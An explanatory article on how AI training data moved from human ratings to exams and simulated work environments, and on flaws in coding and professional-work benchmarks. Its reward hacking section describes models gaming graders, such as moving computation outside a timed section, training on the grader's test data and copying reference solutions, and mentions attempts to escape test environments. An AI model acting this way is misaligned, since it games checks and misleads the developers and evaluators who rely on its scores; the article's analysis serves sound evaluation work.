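# From passing benchmarks to doing real work: how AI training data changed and why experts are still needed

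## What training data used to be, and what a training environment is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the training software adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. After pretraining, the model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and works.

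Most pretraining text already existed, but people have to make most post-training data. Since 2020, AI developers have asked people first for sample answers and ratings, then for difficult exam questions, and then for simulated workplaces where a model can practise. They still use the older kinds of data.

### Sample answers and ratings

OpenAI set the early pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, picking people who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had written themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked the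 model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Here the reward model scored the responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

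A model learns from a sample answer by imitating it. It learns from a ranking which of its own answers people prefer. Together, sample answers and rankings worked very well for their purpose. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

But preferences are weak evidence. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A rating also records what a person thinks on reading an answer, which works well for a story about a frog but much less well for a tax return, where a mistake may be in a line that takes an hour to check. Raters who could not have done the work themselves are poorly equipped to judge it.

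The demand for specialists follows from that. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a data vendor (a company that sells training tasks, environments or experts' time to AI developers). In a recorded talk, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he dates the turn away from low-skilled crowdsourcing to around 2024. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues that this happened because models had mastered what cheap labelling could teach, and experts' tacit knowledge had become the bottleneck. All of them have an interest in this being true, since Foody's company sells to AI developers, and Besiroglu and colleagues used their essay to recruit engineers to build training environments. Still, The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* described the same move at Scale AI, Toloka and Turing,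 so the vendors were at least running their own businesses as if it were true.

### Questions with one right answer

Much of the specialists' early work was writing exam questions. GPQA, for example, is a graduate-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Its questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, was still using it in June of that year.

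*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader exam, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to try every question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

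Questions of this type are good for training as well as testing because a computer can mark them. Once a specialist has written the answer, a model can attempt the question thousands of times without anyone having to read the attempts. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

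The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested how well a model could learn from checkable answers alone. According to the since-updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without sample answers, from simple rules that checked whether the answer matched, the code worked and the output had the right format. The model became a strong reasoner, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for the full version, the company collected thousands of sample answers and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to reason from checkable questions, but it apparently learns rather little from them about how to present its answers.

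The exams quickly became less useful as a measure of AI progress. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared, o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8%. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 64.7% with tools for searching the web and running code. That figure comes from the page *Humanity's Last Exam* in a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer, which was part of why the early scores were low. Tools explain only a small part of the rise, since Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them.

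An exam's format limited what it could measure more than its difficulty did. To make automatic marking possible, Phan and colleagues banned open-ended questions and asked for short answers that everyone in the field would accept. Most office work doesn't have answers like that. Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed this mismatch in 2022, when open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of OpenAI customers' use, and classification and question answering about 18%. Phan and colleagues also acknowledged that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not, on its own, suggest that a model could do research independently. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said of training data that mathematics tasks are easy to produce, but that what a model learns from them does not transfer as well to other abilities.

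### A spreadsheet task, taken apart

Suppose a company wants a model to turn a raw sales file into a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain give nearly the same example, which is enough to define the main terms.

The *environment* is a simulated setting, with files, software and tools, in which the model can act and see the results. In this example, it is a working copy of a spreadsheet program with the sales file loaded. The model can open sheets, type into cells, write formulas and see the spreadsheet change. The *task* is the instruction to build the table, together with a way to score the result. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score. For a table of revenue by region, a short program that compares the finished table with a reference solution is enough.

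Suppose the sales director also wants a one-page memo on why revenue fell in the north. Many different memos could be good, so comparing the text with a reference would not work. The usual solution is a *rubric*, a list of separately checkable criteria that a good result must meet. A rubric for the memo might require it to state the size of the fall correctly, leave out cancelled orders, name the lost customer behind most of the drop, and not attribute the drop to a price rise that came later. A second model can read the memo and mark each criterion as met or not.

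Somebody has to know that cancelled orders are a trap. Foody compares writing a rubric to writing a professor's marking scheme for an essay, because the writer has to foresee both the different good routes to a result and the dozens of ways to go wrong. Foody says a model can't reliably do this for work at the edge of its own ability, since it would be marking its own work. Foody is a vendor, and this argument supports hiring people through vendors. Still, it is fairly plausible for the memo, though much less so for the table, where the program needs no judgement.

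Training for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports, was a halfway stage between exams and environments. Foody describes it as a lighter form of environment because the model had one tool, search, and experts wrote rubrics for the reports, but nobody had to build copies of office software, which came in 2025. Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, now reports that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve environments. Each of its tasks starts from a known state of the software, so developers can reset and rerun it. Its graders check for actual changes in the system, such as an altered record, rather than a plausible message claiming that the work is done.

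People in the trade use "environment" loosely, and some mean a single container holding a single task. That is often accurate for coding, because setting up a copy of a code project costs little, but one simulated spreadsheet program may serve hundreds of tasks. Quality also varies. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites on offer are useless because they are buggy.

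Their interviewees work at start-ups that build environments, at the leading AI labs and at smaller, newer ones. Nine spoke to Barber and Denain on calls and nine sent written answers. It is an informal sample with plenty of sellers in it, but little else from inside this market is public. The interviewees described three uses for an environment. Reinforcement learning is the main one by a wide margin: an employee of one start-up put requests for it at perhaps 10 to 20 times those for testing. Testing works with the same ingredients, except that the score goes into a comparison of models and leaves the weights alone. (A task that has served for training is no longer a fair test, so developers need to keep some tasks held out.)

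The remaining use is to produce example solutions. A developer lets a model attempt the task, keeps a successful attempt, and trains a model to imitate it, much as GPT-3 was once trained to imitate contractors. This makes sense when good attempts are easy to get but a trustworthy grader is not, or when all the attempts look alike. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to choose it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. The vendors often do not know which use their customers intend.

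### One training step in numbers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used method for updating a model based on scores. Older methods trained an additional model, often about as large as the main one, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead has the main model attempt the same task many times (DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question) and uses the group's average score as the estimate, which takes much less computing power and memory.

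Each attempt then receives an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse it did than its siblings:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts at the spreadsheet task succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.33. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about +2.65. Each failure gets (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about −0.38, so the fourteen failures together have exactly the same weight as the two successes.

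The training software now adjusts the weights so that the steps in the two successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the failed ones slightly less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model, and many versions add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model. In the basic form, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt included a pointless detour through the wrong worksheet, the steps in that detour also get +2.65, and this error averages out only over many other attempts.

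If all 16 attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every reward equals the mean. All the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all 16 succeed. The formula gives these values for groups of 16:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
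| 11 | +0.67 | −1.48 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A useful task therefore has to be hard for the model at its current stage of training, but still solvable. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab that can run more attempts per task can learn from harder tasks, because it is more likely to see a success. On a task with a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is 28% with 16 attempts, 73% with 64, and 92% with 128.

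Another problem with a pass rate of zero is that nobody can tell a very hard task from a broken one. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Foody's rule of thumb is that a model should ideally fail on a single attempt but succeed once or twice in 16, as in the worked example.

At the upper end, one suggestion was to drop a task at a pass rate of around 70% and move on to harder ones. The advantages are still far from zero in the table's row for 11 successes out of 16, which is about 70%. Presumably the task is dropped because computing time is expensive and a model that already succeeds most of the time has less left to gain. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the advantages when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, so a lone success counts for a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*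 (2025), a textbook, lists this among the formula's biases.

The interviewees also wanted tasks of varying difficulty, because no single level stays right for long. One person described a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it becomes able to solve some of those at 0%. A task that was too hard last spring may be ideal now and too easy by the summer, so the developer has to keep buying new ones. Foody says Mercor's prices range from $50 to $10,000 per task.

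### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, so a reward of 1 doesn't always mean that the model built the table correctly. If the model can open the folder that holds the reference solution, it can copy the solution and get full marks. If the grader checks only the regional totals, the model can type in six numbers that look right, with no formulas behind them, and the table will be wrong as soon as someone updates the sales file.

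The problem is older than language models. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat game that pursued reward at the expense of other measures of success. More recent cases are subtler. The digest that gives Claude Mythos Preview's exam scores also has a page on *Reward Hacking*, with two examples from tests of AI research skills. Asked to speed up some training code, the model found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the clock measured almost nothing. In a forecasting task, it found the test data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data.

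Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a good environment. "High reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked," one said. Another called this resistance the minimum requirement and described coding tasks in which a model looks up the solution online or finds a later version of the project, which already contains the fix, among the files it was given.

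The arithmetic of GRPO shows why a grader that is hard to cheat matters more than realism or difficulty. If one of the two successes in the earlier group of 16 attempts copied the reference file, it receives the same +2.65 advantage as the honest one, so half of the encouragement goes to copying. On a harder task, where the only success among 64 attempts might be a hack, its advantage is nearly +8 and there is no honest success to compete with it. After the update the model copies more often, so the next group contains more copied successes and the pass rate climbs, which looks like learning on a chart. A grader that can be cheated therefore does most harm on the hard tasks that developers most want to buy, whereas a dull or unrealistic task wastes money but doesn't teach the model anything bad.

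The harm can spread beyond the task. Fortune (2026) defines reward hacking to include harmful actions taken in pursuit of a reward, and reports that Anthropic has built a system that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit its test environment. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that Chinese data vendors supply the country's leading labs with unreliable environments that induce reward hacking, and that the labs assign too few people to the problem. They propose to do the auditing themselves, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

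The interviewees thought that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the preceding year. The two Mythos Preview cases complicate that, since the digest describes them as new kinds of hack that earlier models had not shown. A more capable model may try to cheat less often and still find flaws that nobody had thought to fix. Checking for such flaws is slow. One founder said that a grader rarely works the first time and that it takes "many many iterations" of letting a model attempt the task, reading how it got its high scores, fixing the flaw it exploited, and running it again.

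## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that lost its value

Tests that compare models also use graders, and those graders fail in much the same ways as the ones used in training. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. For about eighteen months it was the standard test of how well a model could program. Its tasks and grading code are public, so outsiders too could look for faults.

### How the test works

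Many software projects keep their code in a public repository, where users report bugs as "issues". Someone with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes a few new tests. A project maintainer then decides whether to merge it. In 2023, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, a coding test built from past issues and pull requests.

Each task starts from an issue that somebody has since fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. Two sets of hidden tests then grade the edit, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The tests in one set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the bug is gone. The tests in the other set passed both before and after the fix, so a failure means the model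 has broken something that used to work. The model solves the task only if its edit passes every test in both sets.

The design takes little extra effort, because programmers had already written the tasks, solutions and tests in the course of their work. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and a different fix can be just as good. One issue reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores one of its settings. After a discussion that the model doesn't have access to, the people who fixed it decided to show users a warning, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning.

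OpenAI therefore worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any one of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. The developers estimated that 196 of these would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set was easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the broken tasks had probably made the models look less capable than they were.

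### The rise in scores and OpenAI's audit

By early 2025 the leading models could solve 40–52% of the problems. That range comes from *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A year later the record was 80.9%, but progress had slowed, with the last six points taking six months. Either the remaining problems were very hard or something was wrong with them.

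On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of its test cases rejected correct solutions, and some of the answers were in models' training data.

The evidence for the first reason is an audit of 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

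In one faulty problem, the model has to make a code-analysis tool read Python's type hints. The human programmer had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The description doesn't mention that name, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails immediately. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

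The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible and everything else were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, not far above where progress had slowed. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work but tends to miss tests that accept incorrect work, because models can pass those. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so 16.4% is best read as a minimum.

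### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was always at risk of it because its answers are public code, which developers use to train their models. OpenAI warned on launch day that large models were likely to be contaminated.

The first signs came from the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered this too, so the case is weaker evidence than it may seem. But it shows how the two faults reinforce each other. If a test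 requires a name that nobody could guess, almost the only way to pass is to have seen the answer, so the score on that problem measures memory.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the issue. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks, and people reviewed the strongest examples. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated problems. The evidence that all three models had seen part of the test is convincing, but it doesn't show how many points of the 80.9% came from memory.

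Nick Heiner, who works for the data vendor Surge, gave a similar account at an engineering conference. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), he says that Claude Opus will complete a SWE-bench Verified prompt verbatim if given the beginning, and can reproduce answers too. Surge also looked at how well models remember other material from the same repositories, which is the right comparison because any good coding model will have learned a lot of popular public code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites a looser comparison by Liang and colleagues, in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for the test and up to 53% for repositories outside SWE-bench. The gap could reflect familiarity with the test or just with its well-known projects, and the 53% suggests that some apparent recall is good guessing.

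Heiner also complained that Anthropic reported a SWE-bench score for Claude Opus 4.8 without disclosing this contamination. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper introducing a newer coding test, reports that the release notes for the previous version, Opus 4.7, describe screening the SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization and leaving the flagged problems out of the headline scores. Heiner has a commercial interest, since Surge sells human-made data and competes with Mercor, whose APEX test he criticises in the same talk. But his account of Opus fits what OpenAI found in an earlier version.

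### Rejecting good work and accepting bad work

A grader can make models look worse than they are by rejecting good work, or better than they are by accepting bad work. These errors affect different models and tasks, so they don't necessarily cancel out.

Heiner describes a grader that rejects correct answers in a task from AutomationBench, a test in which models operate business software. The grader checks a phone number against a single fixed string, but the instructions don't say which format to use. Anthropic's small model Haiku and its much stronger model Fable both score 20%. Haiku's low score reflects real mistakes. Fable gets the number right 80% of the time, but three-quarters of its correct answers are in a format the grader doesn't accept. Someone choosing between the two models based on this task would see no reason to pay for the better one. These figures cover only one AutomationBench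 task, but they show that a grading error can hide a fourfold difference between models rather than lower every score by the same amount.

In training, the same fault would give a correct phone number in the wrong format as low a reward as a wrong number. The model would presumably soon learn the accepted format, which is harmless. With the scikit-learn warning, it would have to learn the exact text of one message, which is useless elsewhere.

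Heiner's example of the opposite error is IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. One prompt asks for a story in which the letter I appears no more than once. The grader counts the letter but doesn't check whether the response is a story. A response can even get full marks by replacing every I with a Cyrillic character that looks the same.

Coding tests can be just as lax. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit, done with help from Claude, of 100 random problems from a newer benchmark in the SWE-bench family. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task asks for users to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address, so a solution that ignores the request can still pass. Another task rejects correct code. The original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved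 like "is one of", and the test still expects that behavior because it was written before they fixed the check.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

OpenAI's audit could reveal little about how often SWE-bench Verified accepts bad work. METR investigated this by asking people who maintain the code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn and the others on Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the test's 500 problems. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

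METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from a model, and mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those, which indicates how much such decisions vary from one reviewer to the next. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points.

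Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug, although they had passed tests meant to catch those failures. METR also converted the results into a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

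METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, and METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally run. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The gap helps explain METR's earlier finding, from early 2025, that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though models at the time already did fairly well on the benchmark.

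METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. To support this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches on 27 issues, and they found that valid work had failed the tests on only one issue. But that sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests or other faults in at least 16% of all the problems. If that share applied to these three projects, and maintainers would have merged about half of the wrongly failed patches, as they did with those that passed, the gap would shrink by about 8 points, to 16. This estimate is rough, but METR's assumption probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

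### Benchmaxxing, and the case for public tests

*Benchmaxxing* is raising a model's scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, in ways that do little for its users. Heiner calls it "the exploitation of benchmark misalignment with human preference". It is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

According to Heiner, working towards a test usually improves both a model's score and people's opinion of it at first. Later the score keeps rising while people's opinion levels off and eventually falls. He illustrates the last stage with an answer to "What time is it?" that has bullet points, emoji and several options. Such formatting did well on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Developers can also be selective about what they publish. Heiner cites a chart showing that Meta tested 27 private versions of a model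 on LM Arena before releasing Llama 4, without disclosing the testing.

Contamination can happen by accident, whereas benchmaxxing involves a developer's choices. OpenAI's evidence about SWE-bench Verified establishes the first and not the second.

Moving to a newer public test did not solve the problem for long. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The critical audit of 100 of its problems appeared the next day. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI then audited the test itself, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,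 and withdrew its recommendation. One review, by AI agents under human supervision, found 200 broken tasks, and another, by engineers, found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. About 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. To reach 80.3%, the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests account for some of those passes. In 9.4% of all the tasks, engineers judged inadequate test coverage to be the most common fault. Lucky guesses and memory may account for the rest.

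There is still a good case for keeping public tests. They are cheap to run, since a computer can mark 500 patches overnight, while METR had to pay four maintainers to cover 95 problems. Anyone can also give the same problems to every model, so outsiders can compare models without taking a developer's word for the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed", but Epoch AI has run 484 of the problems on its own systems, and METR used patches from those runs in its maintainer study. Narrower tests can also help explain why a model did a whole job badly, as Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues for tests of reasoning.

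People can also repair a public test, because they can read it. Models have made this easier. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks before any engineer looked at them. OpenAI says this kind of search was previously too costly or impractical. But SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired test, and at least 82 faulty problems remained after 93 developers had worked on it. Correcting a grader also doesn't help when a model has memorised the answers.

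The comparisons seem meaningful when the differences are large. The rise from 33% to 75% surely reflected real progress, and METR's maintainers also accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A two-point lead near the ceiling could have many causes other than better coding ability.

### How developers and researchers measure coding ability now

The classic test had four features: it was text-only, it was easy to grade, an expert could finish it in a few hours, and experts did better than models. Epoch AI considers this combination obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of the four. One example it gives is AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. AlgoTune has no obvious ceiling, so models can keep improving after they pass the best human result.

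*SWE Atlas* uses only public repositories, but its tasks go beyond fixing bugs to include writing tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). It checks for contamination by comparing the models' successful solutions with the original ones. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the similarity was far lower than copying would produce, although according to the paper this doesn't rule out contamination.

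METR has mainly made its tasks longer. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons had taken human contractors eight hours or less. By November, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

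Models do less well at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to show.

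The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Better human timings would help, but each takes a specialist days of work.

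Another approach is to measure what people achieve *with* a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot didn't test whether the model could do the job alone, but employers often don't need to know that.

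Developers also have records of how their own staff use models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations go beyond what METR measured directly, which may explain part of the gap. A smaller trial at Epoch AI also found a shortfall. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmark scores.

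## Tests built from professional work: OpenAI's GDPval and Surge's tax test

Programming is unusual among professions because a computer can check much of the work. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a nursing care plan or a legal brief is good. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which tests this kind of work in 44 occupations and uses people from those occupations to judge the results. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), because OpenAI started from the industries that contribute most to it.

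### How OpenAI chose the jobs and the experts

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also concierges, private detectives and supervisors of police officers.

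The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, after a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts' former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing, the BBC and the US Department of Justice.

Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished product of professional work. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the deliverable is either a real work product or a similar one that an expert made. OpenAI has since asked contractors for files from their past jobs. At least three people reviewed every task, and one had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material supplied.

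The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, and the paper's scores come from those 220. Experts needed about seven hours per task on average, but a few very long tasks raise that average. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less.

### A stage plot for a touring band

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks in full. The model plays the role of a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a one-page stage plot that shows each venue where the musicians and their equipment go.

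The request is long and covers both the band's equipment and the page layout. Both lead singers use in-ear monitors but also like to hear themselves through floor speakers. The drummer also sings and wants a floor speaker at about the 10 o'clock position. The bass player doesn't sing but wants a microphone "for talking and occasional banter", and also plays the accordion. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top, and the floor speakers must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

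This is recognisably real work, and there are many ways to get it wrong. For example, stage right is the performers' right, so it belongs on the left of this page. But the request already includes most of what the technician would normally have to find out, such as where the speaker should go, which on a real tour somebody has to ask the drummer.

### Blind comparison

Experts from the occupation grade a task by reviewing the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranking the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Even without labels, a deliverable's style could hint at which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally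 referred to itself by name.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict the experts' verdicts. The paper scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measures how well two judges agree on a deliverable like this:

agreement = 1 − |one judge's score − the other judge's score|

If an expert calls a deliverable a win and the automated grader calls it a tie, the agreement is 0.5. Over the whole set, average agreement was 66% between the automated grader and experts, and 71% between experts. Two judges choosing between win and loss by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. The grader's agreement with experts was therefore 16 points above chance, roughly three-quarters of the experts' 21-point margin.

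The automated grader also did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading. It excludes 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading because, for instance, the grader can't go online or identify sounds other than speech.

The 71% agreement between professionals is not high either. OpenAI's contractors agreed about as often in 2022 when they ranked chatbot answers. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons per model removes most of the random disagreement, but it doesn't remove preferences that most experts share, such as a liking for attractive slides.

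### What a "win or tie" rate means

OpenAI usually reports the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable was better than the professional's or as good. Suppose experts compare ten stage plots by each of three models with ten by human technicians:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 7 | 3 | 70% |

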